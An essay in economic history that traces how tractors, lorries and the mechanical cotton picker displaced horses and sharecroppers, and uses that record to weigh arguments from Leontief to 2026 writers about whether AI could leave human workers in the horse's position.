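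Steckel and White also estimate that farm machinery made the country's output 8 percent larger in 1954 than it would have been with the methods of 1910. The people who had worked with the horses got very different shares of this large gain.

### What owning land was worth

A farmer who owned his land did not have to persuade anyone to keep him on. He could buy a tractor and take over a neighbour's fields, or rent his own to a neighbour and live on the rent and wages from a job in town.

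The historian Paul Conkin's brother-in-law ran a dairy farm in Pennsylvania. He bought the farm next door, rented more land when 400 acres was still not enough, and kept farming until he died in 1994. Conkin himself grew up on a small tobacco farm in Tennessee and left to become a professor. He still owned the farm when he published *A Revolution Down on the Farm* (2008), and a neighbour was paying him rent for pasture and hay.

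Owning land did not guarantee a living from farming. Conkin reports that fewer than 350,000 farm operators now grow all but about a tenth of output, work that took around six million operators in the 1930s. By 1954, according to Steckel and White, almost half of farm operators had a paid job away from the farm, and more than a million worked at it over 200 days a year. So owners also depended on demand for their labour, but they had a house, some income and something to sell while they looked for work.

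Farm owners also had the government's help. Federal farm loans, crop payments and state bans on foreclosure saved between 28,000 and 120,000 farms from failing in the 1930s, according to a study by Rucker and Alston cited in *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen, 2005). Of these measures, the crop payments did the most to widen the gap between people who owned land and people who only worked on it.

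### Why landlords kept sharecroppers until the 1930s

A sharecropper worked a plot on a landlord's plantation, usually with the landlord's mule and tools, and got part of the crop as pay. In most of the Deep South the law treated him as an employee. The landlord owned the cotton, and the cropper had only a claim to his share of it, as Whatley (1983) explains in *Labor for the Picking*. A share tenant typically owned a mule and kept more of the crop, though in practice landlords supervised both closely.

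A planter with a tractor in the 1920s still needed sharecroppers to pick the cotton, much as Corn Belt farmers with tractors still needed horses. A share of the crop gave the sharecroppers a reason to stay until the harvest. Informed observers therefore expected plantations to keep their tenants and mules until somebody invented a mechanical cotton picker.

Landlords knew how much they depended on these workers and tried to stop them from leaving. The Mississippi flood of 1927 permanently drove many Black families out of the counties it covered. Landowners there later bought more machinery than landowners in similar nearby counties that had not flooded.

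The Depression gave landlords a better alternative to sharecroppers years before a mechanical picker went on sale. With so many people out of work, a planter could hire pickers by the day when the cotton was ready, so he no longer had to support families all year to be sure of a harvest. This weakened the croppers' bargaining position, even though they could pick as well as ever.

### Paying landowners to plant less cotton

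In May 1933 Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act to raise crop prices by paying farmers to grow less. Farmers signed contracts to take some of their land out of production, and for each idled acre they received a national rate per pound multiplied by their usual yield. Fishback and colleagues report that farmers signed up 73 percent of eligible cotton land in 1933 and 94 percent by 1935. The Supreme Court struck down the act in January 1936, but within seven weeks Congress replaced it with a similar law and called the money a payment for conserving soil.

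Less cotton meant less work for croppers. The contracts required landlords to pass on part of the money and keep their normal number of tenants, but Time's *Bootleg Slavery* reported that lawyers had correctly told landlords that the contract had "no legal teeth". Some 7,000 sharecroppers wrote to the head of the programme in protest. Before the New Deal, tenants had received about 60 percent of cotton income and landlords 40 percent, and officials admitted that the split might now be reversed.

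Croppers could complain to a county committee, but tenants had no place on these committees, according to Holley's *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program*. Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944) describes the committees as almost entirely white, with too many landowners. The committees still upheld many complaints that landlords had kept tenants' cheques.

The government then changed the rules to help tenants, paying them directly and increasing their portion of the payments until it roughly matched their share of the crop. Myrdal cites a survey of about 3,000 plantation families in which the average payment to a tenant rose from $11 in 1934 to $27 in 1937, when a family's net cash income was about $300 a year.

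This gave landlords a stronger reason to get rid of tenants. Landlords had previously been able to pocket the cheques and so take the tenants' money without evicting anybody. Day labourers had no claim to the payments, so on the survey's averages, a planter who replaced twenty tenant families with day labour could keep an extra $220 a year under the 1934 payments and $540 under those of 1937. Myrdal thinks the new incentive may be the main reason most of the decline in tenants and croppers came after 1935.

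A cropper's right to part of the payment was worth little without a right to stay on the land. Relief agencies fed some families in the off-season, which at first made it cheaper for planters to keep workers. But relief also made it easier to let them go. A relief official in Arkansas reported that landlords were unloading tenants onto the relief rolls wholesale.

### How much the payments mattered

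It is hard to separate the effects of payments and tractors on the evictions of the 1930s, because each made the other more attractive. The payments gave landlords money for a tractor and a reason to farm the land themselves, and a tractor let them farm it with fewer people.

Whatley studied 23 counties along the Mississippi in Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where plantations covered most of the farmland. He calculated what a landlord would earn with and without tenants under the payment rules, then estimated how many tenants the rules would displace. His estimate was close to the number who were actually displaced. He admits that errors may have cancelled out, because some landlords probably kept their tenants and shared the money, while unemployment made pickers easier to hire and encouraged other landlords to evict more tenants. He concludes that the payments and the Depression together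 caused the displacement, and that the displacement led to the use of machinery.

Lee Alston, another economic historian, argued that landlords did not need to evict anyone to get the money. Croppers had such poor alternatives in the Depression that a landlord could tell them to sign over their payments or accept a smaller share of the crop. In the bargaining formula, either demand would push the cropper towards his fallback. Alston thought improved tractors did more to end tenancy, partly because a few men on machines were easier to supervise than many families with mules.

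Fishback and colleagues describe some evidence for his view from plantations in Jefferson County, Arkansas. Between 1930 and 1937, croppers there mostly stayed croppers, some wage workers became croppers, and tenants tended to drop to cropper status. This pattern would be expected if landlords worsened the terms but kept the people, though the evidence covers only one county and ends just as the larger payments to tenants began.

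*New Deal or No Deal in the Cotton South* (Depew, Fishback and Rhode, 2013), a later and broader statistical study of the Cotton South, found that the cotton programme played a significant part in displacing Black and white sharecroppers, and Black tenants who managed their own farms, even though the contracts forbade it. This counts against Alston's view that landlords could usually leave the tenancy system as it was, but it does not rule out that those who stayed also got worse terms.

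According to research cited by Fishback and his co-authors, crop payments had almost no effect on local shop sales in the counties that received them, whereas spending on public works and relief raised sales. The payments were also associated with people moving away and, in the South, with higher infant mortality among both Black and white families. We would expect this pattern if landowners gained and the people who worked for them lost.

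### Croppers without votes, and their union

Most croppers could not punish a politician for this, because Southern states had spent decades using poll taxes, literacy tests and whites-only primaries to keep Black people and many poor white people from voting. The poll tax was usually one or two dollars a year, a lot for a family with $300 in cash, and some states also demanded unpaid tax from earlier years. A Black sharecropper quoted in Macmillan's *The American Promise* said that the politicians, the judge and the sheriff were all landlords.

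In early 1935 some of the farm programme's lawyers ruled that the cotton contract required landlords to keep the same tenants, not just the same number. The head of the programme, Chester Davis, overruled them and dismissed several. President Roosevelt let Davis's decision stand. Whatley notes that this was politically convenient, since Roosevelt needed the support of southern congressmen and the Black people hurt by the decision could not vote.

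In 1934 Black and white sharecroppers and other tenants in Arkansas formed the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union. According to the Mississippi Secretary of State, the union helped members claim the farm payments. A strike at picking time in autumn 1935 raised pay on some plantations. Planters most needed workers then, and a few days' delay could spoil the crop. The union had much less leverage during the rest of the year, and a landlord could respond to a member's complaint by taking away both his job and his house.

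Myrdal called the croppers' organisations weak and scattered. He had expected the scale of the displacement to cause a public outcry, but few people understood what was happening except the officials, reformers and journalists who followed the subject. When the government lent money to poor tenants, the average citizen saw the loans as charity and did not know that federal policy had caused part of the distress. Even the government's reports on tenancy contained little about the wholesale fall in the number of tenants.

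In 1936 the Delta Cooperative Farm in Mississippi took in evicted sharecropper families and tried to make them owners of the machines. Its founders hoped that workers would benefit from mechanisation if they owned the means of production. The farm closed after six years, according to a thesis by Yelnosky (2023). Large plantations with machinery and day labourers took over. The new jobs driving the machines went mainly to white workers, and Myrdal predicted that Black workers would be left with seasonal jobs until machines did those too.

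### The mechanical picker

Machines could pick cotton on a commercial scale from 1948, when International Harvester began regular production of mechanical pickers. Over the next sixteen years, hand picking almost disappeared. Mae Bertha Carter, a Mississippi sharecropper, remembered the arrival of the machines as "the time we was told to leave the farm". But cotton experts reported in 1954 that one planter after another in the same region denied that machines had displaced a single family from his land.

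Economists have tried to settle this by looking at pickers' pay. If better jobs elsewhere drew pickers away, growers should have had to pay more to keep the rest, whereas pay should have fallen if growers simply needed fewer pickers.

| What changed | Number of pickers | Picking pay |
|---|---|---|
| Better jobs drew workers away | falls | rises |
| Growers needed fewer workers | falls | falls |

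Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machines. Donald Holley later used a similar method and attributed 60 percent to wages and 40 percent to machines. But Grove and Heinicke (2003) point out in *Better Opportunities or Worse?* that inflation-adjusted pay for picking fell 31 percent between 1949 and 1964. That drop is hard to reconcile with the view that workers mostly left for better jobs.

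Growers had reasons besides machines to need fewer pickers, so the fall in pay does not prove that machines caused it. Cotton prices were falling, and the government was again paying farmers not to plant. In 1958 farmers took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, 29 percent of what they had planted two years before. Grove and Heinicke therefore estimated the effect of each factor separately, using better data from twelve states. They found that lower demand for pickers mattered more than workers leaving by choice, and that mechanisation and the acreage programmes were the main causes. Wages elsewhere drew people away, but much less than Peterson and Kislev had thought.

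Their result seems more believable, mainly because it fits the fall in pay, but it concerns jobs, not migration. Some hand pickers lost their work and stayed where they were, and others moved for reasons that had little to do with cotton. In separate work, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of Black migration from the South in the 1950s to the mechanical picker alone.

In 1950, between 75 and 100 growers in South Carolina bought cotton-picking machines in case they ran short of labour, and still had the crop picked by hand. The machines had not yet displaced anyone, but they gave growers a better fallback when negotiating pay with their pickers. A study that counts only the cotton picked by machine would miss this effect.

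The federal government subsidised and coordinated the mechanisation of cotton. Petitions for help with retraining or moving displaced farm workers failed.

### Leaving for the cities

Black southerners had begun moving north for factory work during the First World War, but the Depression took away much of this opportunity. Holley writes that when landlords evicted tenants in the early 1930s, even the cities had stopped providing jobs for large numbers of rural migrants. War production brought jobs back after 1940, and cotton growers who had once had more workers than they needed soon complained of a shortage.

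Most people who moved earned more. Steckel and White cite research from the period showing that farm wages were well below other wages, even for people with similar schooling. They attribute the gap to machines making farm labour redundant faster than people could leave. The economist James Heckman, whose work Grove and Heinicke discuss, found that Black workers made little progress in catching up with white workers within any one region before 1965, so most of their gains by then must have come from moving between regions.

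Segregation in the cities increased as migrants arrived, and it cut many of them off from good schools, housing and jobs. The gap in unemployment between Black and white workers widened. Those who left also tended to have more education than those who stayed, so some of their success reflects advantages they already had. Many of the people who lost work to the machines never left the South, which may help explain why pockets of deep poverty persisted there.

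Black migrants could also vote once they moved north, because northern states did not keep them from the polls as southern states did. Their growing numbers in northern cities helped make the treatment of Black southerners a national issue. Those who stayed in the South waited much longer to vote, and in Mississippi only about 7 percent of Black adults had registered by 1964. By the time the Voting Rights Act passed in 1965, growers needed few hand pickers.

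Alston and another economic historian, Joseph Ferrie, argue that as long as Southern landowners wanted cheap labour, they used their great influence in Congress to block federal programmes that would have given farm workers another source of support. In their account, the landowners dropped their opposition once machines could do the work.

If Alston and Ferrie are right, being needed did these workers real harm as well as some good. A planter had reason to keep his workers fed, as a horse's owner did. But a cropper, unlike a horse, could have refused a bad contract if he had welfare to fall back on, so the planter also had reason to keep welfare from him. Once the planter no longer needed the cropper, he stopped opposing welfare, but by then he was no longer offering the cropper a contract.

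### The teamsters change vehicles

Wagon drivers fared far better, although lorries replaced their horses faster than tractors replaced mules. A lorry still needed a driver. Each driver could move more goods in a day, but people shipped so much more by road once it was cheap that the country ended up with more drivers, just as it had ended up with more horses after the railways came.

The drivers also had an organisation before engines replaced their horses. They founded the International Brotherhood of Teamsters in 1903, when nearly all its members drove horses. The union claimed the job of delivering goods, whether by horse or by motor, whereas the Horse Association of America later tied its future to the animals. By about 1910 the union had added chauffeurs to its name.

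That name also included stablemen, whose work depended on horses. Garages needed mechanics but had no stalls to muck out, and in 1940 the union replaced "stablemen" in its title with "warehousemen". Union membership could not save the stablemen's jobs because the work no longer existed. Some older drivers who never learned to handle a motor vehicle must have lost work too, though membership totals do not show how many.

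The Teamsters union was still weak in 1933, with only about 75,000 members. It grew as lorries spread. In 1934 drivers in Minneapolis stopped most of the city's trucking and, after a violent summer, forced employers to deal with their union. By about 1950 the Teamsters had more than a million members, and in 1964 they won a single national contract for some 400,000 freight drivers.

The engine probably increased the drivers' bargaining power. A strike by a few hundred men could now hold up goods for an entire region and leave employers' expensive lorries idle. The sharecroppers' union had also threatened to stop work at picking time, but planters could bring in day labourers and, later, machines. The law gave farm workers little help, since the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protected the right of most private-sector workers to form unions, excluded them.

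### What people could do that horses could not

Landowners had income and time from their land, and their votes helped them get federal money. Drivers had a union that helped them share in the profits of road transport. Sharecroppers had very little land, voting power or union support. Yet most of them, or their children, eventually found other work, whereas lobbying had failed to find any for plough horses.

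Dealers in California shipped horses displaced by tractors to the South, where farms still used animals. The horses did the same work there, but only until the machines arrived. A man who had ploughed behind a mule in Mississippi could move to Chicago and learn to pack meat or pour steel, because factories there hired people for work that tractors could not do. White adds that millions of people took jobs off the farm while still living in the country.

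This escape was available only when employers were hiring. The croppers whom landlords evicted in the mid-1930s were as able and willing to learn as those who left ten years later, but many ended up on relief. Once war orders led factories to hire, people with the same skills and no more property or votes than before could leave for paid jobs.

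## 1966 to 2026: the horse as a forecast about human work

The sharecroppers who moved to Chicago in the 1940s found work because factories there had jobs that no machine could do. The economist Wassily Leontief doubted that such jobs would always exist. In Scientific American in 1952, he asked whether automatic control systems would cause widespread unemployment. American farms still had several million horses and mules then. By 1966 most of those animals were gone and he was using them as a warning to workers, according to tim h, an economist who writes on the forum LessWrong.

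### Leontief's argument

*Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), an article based on Leontief's testimony to Congress, uses telephone operators as an example. Thirty years earlier, a million long-distance calls had needed several thousand operators, but by 1979 they needed only a few dozen. Statisticians usually measure labour productivity by dividing output by the number of workers, so the operators' productivity soared as they lost their jobs and would become infinite once none were left.

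He then applied the same measure to horses. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tons of grain every year while tractors replace its horses.

| Year | Horses | Tractors | Tons per horse | Tons per tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 10 | 200 |
| 10 | 50 | 15 | 20 | 67 |
| 20 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 40 |

Farmers were giving up horses because tractors were the better value, even though in these made-up figures the horses seem to become ten times as productive while the tractors seem to get worse. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that employers need their workers more.

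Leontief also thought that Americans had lost their usual protection against technological unemployment, a shrinking working week. Between 1870 and the mid-1940s the average week in manufacturing fell from 67 hours to 42, and people took part of the gain from machines as leisure, which he called voluntary technological unemployment. After the war the week stopped shrinking, and he feared that the involuntary kind would follow. He wanted shorter hours, with public support to keep up family incomes. He wrote that the market would not bring this about by itself, but that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote.

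In 1982 he returned to the subject with a different image, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes. He argued that if people found themselves back in Paradise, with every good provided without work, nobody would earn a wage, and everybody would starve unless governments found another way to distribute income. The next April he told readers of a newsletter that farmers had got rid of their horses without causing a political problem, "since horses don't vote".

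The version people usually quote comes from Leontief's chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. Leontief accepted that machines had benefited workers for 200 years. Engines took over physical effort, but somebody had to guide them, so employers needed more mental work and paid more for it. Now, he argued, computers were taking over the mental work too. Any worker who follows specific instructions "can, in principle, be replaced by a machine", he wrote, so the role of humans in production was bound to diminish as the horse's had.

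Leontief answered two objections in advance. The first was that displaced workers would find jobs in another industry. He replied that nothing guarantees this, just as nothing guaranteed that horses would find another economic use after transport and farming. The second was that workers could accept lower pay. He thought this would only delay their replacement, because machines can keep improving while wages, like rations of oats, can only fall so far.

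He also doubted that services would absorb everyone. People spend more of their income on services as they get richer, but this shift has to slow once services make up 60, 70 or even 90 percent of output. If computers are meanwhile replacing people in services, demand for labour eventually falls there too.

Leontief wrote that things would have gone differently if horses had been able to join a political party. Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture, and might have needed only to call the expense necessary for national defence. He was joking about the horses, but he seriously expected human voters to get shorter hours and income support.

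The weak part of the argument is the phrase "in principle". Leontief gave no estimate of how much work consists of following specific instructions, or of when a machine would do it more cheaply than a person. Creative imagination was the one thing he thought machines could not replace, but he expected only a few outstanding people to earn much from it.

### Why most economists dropped the comparison

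American unemployment was above 10 percent from September 1982 to June 1983, and Leontief believed that each business cycle was leaving it higher than the one before. But it later fell. Conversable Economist lists several later periods when the rate was 5.5 percent or lower, and in 2019 it reached its lowest level since the 1960s. Pay did not collapse, although the median worker's inflation-adjusted earnings were little higher in 2025 than in 1979.

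The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. *Jobs threatened by machines* (Porter, 2016) reports that one in twenty American men aged 25 to 54 had no job in the 1960s, and three in twenty had none by 2016. Inequality had also grown. These trends are less comforting than the unemployment rate, but they have several possible causes, so they do not show that Leontief was right about machines.

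Porter found that most economists still rejected the horse analogy. They had long held that the fear behind it rested on the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do. If machines make goods cheaper, people have money left over to spend on other things, and somebody has to make those. The Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff thought it unlikely that millions of workers would be discarded as horses had been. A 2016 study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimated that only 9 percent of American workers faced a high risk of automation, because even the most exposed jobs include tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with customers in person.

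The consensus that technology creates jobs had weakened. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, recalled that when he was a student in the 1970s, economists thought smart people knew this and only stupid people worried. He later asked what the world would look like if the stupid people were right, and decided it would look much like the present.

Leontief's forecast was wrong for at least forty years, which is good evidence that he misjudged the computers of his time but weaker evidence against comparing workers to horses. Somebody who predicted in 1840 that steam would make horses obsolete would have watched their numbers rise for the next seventy years. But a forecast is not much use if no amount of continued demand for workers can count against it, so the comparison has to include a way of telling when that demand is about to fall.

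### 2015: could the same argument have saved the horse?

Brynjolfsson and McAfee tried to separate the good reasons for rejecting Leontief's comparison from the bad ones. One popular reason was that human wants are unlimited, so there will always be work. They replied that demand for transport has grown enormously since 1900 without creating jobs for horses. People can want more of something while needing fewer workers to provide it.

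They thought the best reason for optimism was that people often want to deal with a person. Customers go to a bar partly for the hospitality, and a good teacher or coach inspires people in a way that a book does not. They also expected people to keep many practical advantages over machines for at least the next decade. No robot could clear a table as well as a busboy, and computers had little common sense and rarely produced useful new ideas. But they accepted that these advantages and the demand for human contact might not provide enough jobs for everybody in the long run.

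The rest of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's case did not depend on jobs. They argued that people own all the private wealth in capitalist countries and so can share out the income from machines. Alaska shares its oil revenue this way, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund that voters approved by two to one. They also pointed out that the poorer half of the population has never owned much of the wealth, and that people who get nothing from the market or the government can revolt. They wrote that Leontief had missed such differences between people and horses, which is unfair to him on voting, since he had brought it up in both 1979 and 1983.

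*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) examines why earlier fears about machines did not come true. Early nineteenth-century machines could do only a few of the things people do. They also created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and later inventions led to new industries. A displaced weaver's child could become a telegraph operator, a job that economists in 1810 would have struggled to predict.

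Even this success took a long time to reach workers. By one estimate that Mokyr and colleagues cite, British real wages rose by less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. Factory pay rose, but most people who wove or knitted at home saw their incomes fall. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working life to catch up with productivity.

Mokyr and colleagues admitted it was "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different, because future machines might reason, see and make quick decisions. They still thought that comparative advantage would leave most workers with useful tasks, and called the idea that robots could have a comparative advantage in every activity nonsensical.

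That is arithmetically correct, because a machine that gives up less of other output in one task must give up more in another. But a horse can have a comparative advantage in ploughing and still earn less than its upkeep costs, so "useful tasks" do not guarantee a wage people can live on. Mokyr and colleagues partly allowed for this, since they expected some workers might need the government to top up their pay.

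Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, answered them that September in Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*. He took their reassurance and replaced the workers with horses: "Most horses will still have useful tasks to perform". An economist could have reasoned the same way a century earlier. Firms adopt machines that lower costs, prices fall, and customers spend what they save on other things, which creates work. But the argument doesn't determine who will get the new jobs, and after 1915 they went to people.

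DeLong explained the past demand for human workers much as Leontief had. A loom or a diesel engine is useless unless something controls it, and until recently only a human brain could do that, so every new machine created a job. If machines can control themselves, employers no longer need a person for each new one, and DeLong asked what would then happen to people who owned no property. He called this possible turning point "peak human", by analogy with "peak horse", which he placed in the 1910s.

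### 2025 and 2026: the horse returns

AI that could write and reason brought the analogy back. Tabarrok was answering readers' questions about horses in February 2025, and later that year tim h published an essay on LessWrong that examined the horse's history in economic terms. The essay concluded that the standard reasons for optimism about human work are sound, but that they were also sound for horses while canals and railways spread, and stopped applying once a general substitute arrived. It added that no economic law rules out the same for people.

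In the discussion below the essay, tim h considered why the value of people's work should fall faster than their cost of living. Tractors lowered the price of oats, but the stable and the farmer's time did not get cheaper. AI, however, might make nearly everything cheaper, including what people need to live.

The suggested answer is that people need equipment to be productive, and investors can choose to put their money into machines that need nobody. One way to write the idea is

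output = A × K^α × L^(1 − α) + R × M

Here L is the number of workers, K is the equipment they use and M is the amount of fully automated machinery. A and R measure how productive each way of working is, and α, usually about a third, measures how much equipment matters to a worker's output. Investors move money between K and M until both earn the same return. As automated machines improve, they therefore spend less on equipping workers, and the wage ends up proportional to

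**A^(1 ÷ (1 − α)) ÷ R^(α ÷ (1 − α))**

With α at a third, wages hold steady only if A grows at least a third as fast as R. If automated machines improve by 10 percent a year, people working with equipment have to improve by 3.3 percent. If they improve by only 1.5 percent, wages fall by almost 3 percent a year and halve in about 25 years.

Something similar had happened to English farm horses by 1951. The drills they pulled had worn out and farmers had replaced them with tractor-drawn ones, so the horses were as strong as ever but had less equipment to work with. However, the model has only one product, so it can't account for people preferring a human nurse to a machine, and that may matter a great deal.

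In December 2025 Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that used horses to show how abruptly a steadily improving machine can make a worker obsolete. He wrote that 90 percent of American horses vanished between 1930 and 1950. According to USDA counts, however, the number of horses and mules on farms fell 59 percent over those years, from 19.1 million to 7.8 million. Including the roughly half a million probably still in cities and mines in 1930 barely changes the result. A fall of nearly 90 percent took about forty years, from the peak of 1918 to the late 1950s.

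The horse herd shrank by 4.4 percent a year. Since about 7 percent of horses died or wore out in a normal year, owners could achieve this decline just by raising fewer foals. A 90 percent fall in twenty years would have required a decline of 11 percent a year, which owners could have managed only by getting rid of large numbers of healthy animals.

Jones overstated how fast the horse population declined, but even the correct rate of 4.4 percent a year would be hard on people. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. In an occupation that shrank by 4.4 percent a year, some workers would have to leave in mid-career even if it hired no beginners.

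### Albrecht's reply: where does the saved dollar go?

Albrecht thinks the horse argument assumes what it needs to show, which is that AI is or will become a perfect substitute for people. Two inputs are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at a fixed rate, however much of each a firm already uses. The firm then gives all the work to whichever is cheaper. If AI is a perfect substitute for people, he writes, it will obviously replace them once it is cheaper.

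Most jobs involve more than one task, and automating some of them may make the rest more valuable. An error in surgery or structural engineering can cost far more than a cheaper worker would save, so keeping a person to check the machine can be worth the expense. Corn farmers of the early 1920s kept their teams for a similar reason, because the tractor could not weed.

Albrecht then asks what would have to happen for demand for human labour to disappear from the entire economy. He breaks it down as

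**spending on human labour = total spending × share going to things people help to make × labour's share of the cost of those things**

Demand for human work reaches zero only if no spending pays a worker at any stage of production, from the farmer who grows coffee to the barista who serves it. When AI makes one thing cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, and some of that money may go to workers.

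So far, as manufactured goods have become cheaper, Americans have spent more on health care, education and restaurants, and services now make up about two-thirds of consumer spending. Service industries pay workers a larger share of what the industries earn than goods industries do. Industries that buy the most software paid 67 percent of their value added to workers, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least.

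These figures show that software has complemented human work so far. Railways also complemented horses for seventy years, and the figures do not show how long the current period will last.

Albrecht also describes how the switch happened within single industries, citing the economist James Bessen. Power looms reduced the labour needed for each yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and the number of textile jobs grew for decades. Once customers had about as much cloth as they wanted, further automation reduced employment. Albrecht accepts that AI could do this to many industries, but thinks it very unlikely to happen in all of them at once.

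To show how much would have to go wrong, he supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and that the remaining 15 percent of spending goes to things whose cost is at least 30 percent human labour. Workers would still get at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent, of all income, which he concedes is "not utopia".

Albrecht's calculation rules out only the complete disappearance of paid work, and wages could fall a very long way before that. Horses never disappeared completely either, but three million were left on American farms in 1960, and nobody considers that a good outcome for working horses. Albrecht is right that a falling labour share, meaning the part of national income paid for work, is not the same as falling pay, because the economy may grow faster than the share shrinks. But if workers get 60 percent of income today, a fall to 4.5 percent would leave them with less in total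 unless the economy grew more than thirteenfold.

### When people would be where horses were in 1915

In 1915 American farms had more horses than ever, and most tractors could do little besides plough. The horses were still in a bad position, because more capable tractors were coming. People would be in the same position if AI and robots were about to do nearly every paid task, including the awkward ones left over when a machine does most of a job.

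The machines would also have to take the new tasks. The railway created carting work that only horses could do, but the lorry created jobs in repair and at petrol stations that horses could not do. Displaced people will find other work, as the sharecroppers did, if they can learn new kinds of work faster than machines can, but not if the same AI that takes the old jobs can do the new ones from the first day.

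Finally, the machines would have to be cheap, and costing less than today's wages is not enough. Suppose a person earns $200 a day and needs $60 a day to live, and machines can do any work that person can.

| Machine's cost for the same day's work | What the person can earn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $200 | No change |
| $120 | $120 | A large pay cut, but still a living |
| $40 | $40 | Less than the cost of living |

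Only the last row matches the horse. In the middle row people lose most of what made them prosperous but can still support themselves by working. If AI also made food and housing cheaper, the $60 might fall to $30, and even a wage of $40 would then be enough. But people need land and energy, and the machines' owners would be bidding for them too, which limits how far living costs could fall.

Manufacturers also have to be able to build as many machines as customers want. While machines are scarce, their time is valuable, and so is a person who can save some of it. Horses lost this advantage when tractors became cheap to hire.

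### How close AI was by late 2026

The early studies of AI at work measured people who still did their jobs but used AI as a tool. Albrecht cites one in which customer-support workers solved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and another in which professionals finished writing tasks in 40 percent less time. In an experiment, developers using GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, completed a task 55.8 percent faster.

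More recent tests measure what AI can do alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

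That is several days' work for a person, and it removes much of the mental advantage that Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected people to keep. But most of the tasks involve software, and the longest ones have answers that a tester can check, so the results are weak evidence about jobs like plumbing or nursing. A model that succeeds half the time may also need somebody to check which attempts succeeded.

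AI is most advanced as a substitute for human work in programming, so its effects should appear there early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled the number of changes they submitted, and the share the firm later had to undo did not rise.

Yet Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Downloads did not keep pace with releases. Something other than writing code must be limiting releases and downloads, such as reviewing code, deciding what to build or finding customers.

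Programmers in 2026 are therefore in a position somewhat like that of corn-belt horses in the early 1920s. A machine does much of the job, and they are kept on to do the rest. Farmers still needed horses for weeding until International Harvester built a tractor that could do it. METR reports that models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score, which probably include some of the work programmers still do.

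Official forecasts did not show a collapse in employment. Albrecht cites US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections that the country would add 5.2 million jobs between 2024 and 2034 and that the number of software developers would grow by 17.9 percent. But such projections rely heavily on past trends. International Harvester's assurance that farms would always need some horses was reasonable given the tractors of 1915.

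Employment may also be a late sign of displacement. The price of a horse halved in the ten years after 1915, and breeders cut back sharply, while farms still had most of their horses. If people followed the same pattern, pay and the hiring of beginners would weaken well before the total number of jobs did, so a high employment rate would be poor evidence that workers were safe. Falling pay for beginners would be an earlier sign, but it could have other causes, such as a recession.

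By the end of 2026, AI had met the horse conditions for some software tasks but was a long way from meeting them for work as a whole. The direction is much less in doubt than it was when Leontief wrote. The computers of his day could follow instructions, while the best models in METR's tests succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

### Work that buyers want a person to do

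Some jobs might survive even if machines could do everything, most likely those where customers are paying for a person, as in live music, sport, therapy, teaching or the care of the old. Horses had jobs like this too, such as racing, where a machine could not replace them.

Albrecht relies on the economist Alex Imas, who argues that richer people spend more on goods whose value comes partly from the person who provides them. In experiments, people would pay more for an artwork if they knew that others could not buy the same one. This exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent, but the value of AI-generated art by only 21 percent. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. Albrecht also cites research that credits rising incomes, rather than changes in prices, with over 75 percent of the long shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services.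 If that pattern continues, people made richer by AI would keep buying human services.

It is unclear how well a taste for human-made art predicts what people will want from an accountant. Many jobs involve contact with customers who don't care much about that contact. Passengers may like a chatty cab driver and still take a cheaper driverless car.

The economist Philip Trammell, whom Albrecht treats as his best opponent, expects the preference for people to weaken as the alternatives multiply. He compares it to the demand for original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soda market. The drink still has loyal customers, but its share fell below 20 percent as companies introduced diet versions, energy drinks and flavoured water. Going to a concert also means giving up other ways to spend the evening, and that sacrifice grows as new options appear.

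People who want a human to do the work must also be able to pay for one. Musicians would lose work if their audiences lost their wages, much as demand for riding horses falls in a recession. And the jobs would not go to everyone who needed one, just as Americans who started keeping horses for pleasure chose Quarter Horses and very few wanted mules.

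## Whether owning capital can replace earning a wage

A plough horse was part of the farm's capital, like the plough. When a tractor replaced the horse, the income from the field still went to the farmer, because he owned the tractor too. Somebody who loses a job to a machine can be in the farmer's position if he owns shares in the company that makes the machine. The money he used to receive as a wage could then reach him as a dividend.

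As long as machines own nothing, people as a group can't be priced out of the economy as horses were. All income in an economy goes to someone, as pay or as a return on capital and land. If AI did all the work for no pay, every dollar would go to a human owner. The 2025 forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this argument against Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose economic influence along with their jobs. It also argues that people would stay rich even if AIs earned wages. Anyone could quickly add computers to run more AIs, so competition might push an AI's wage down to the cost of running it. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

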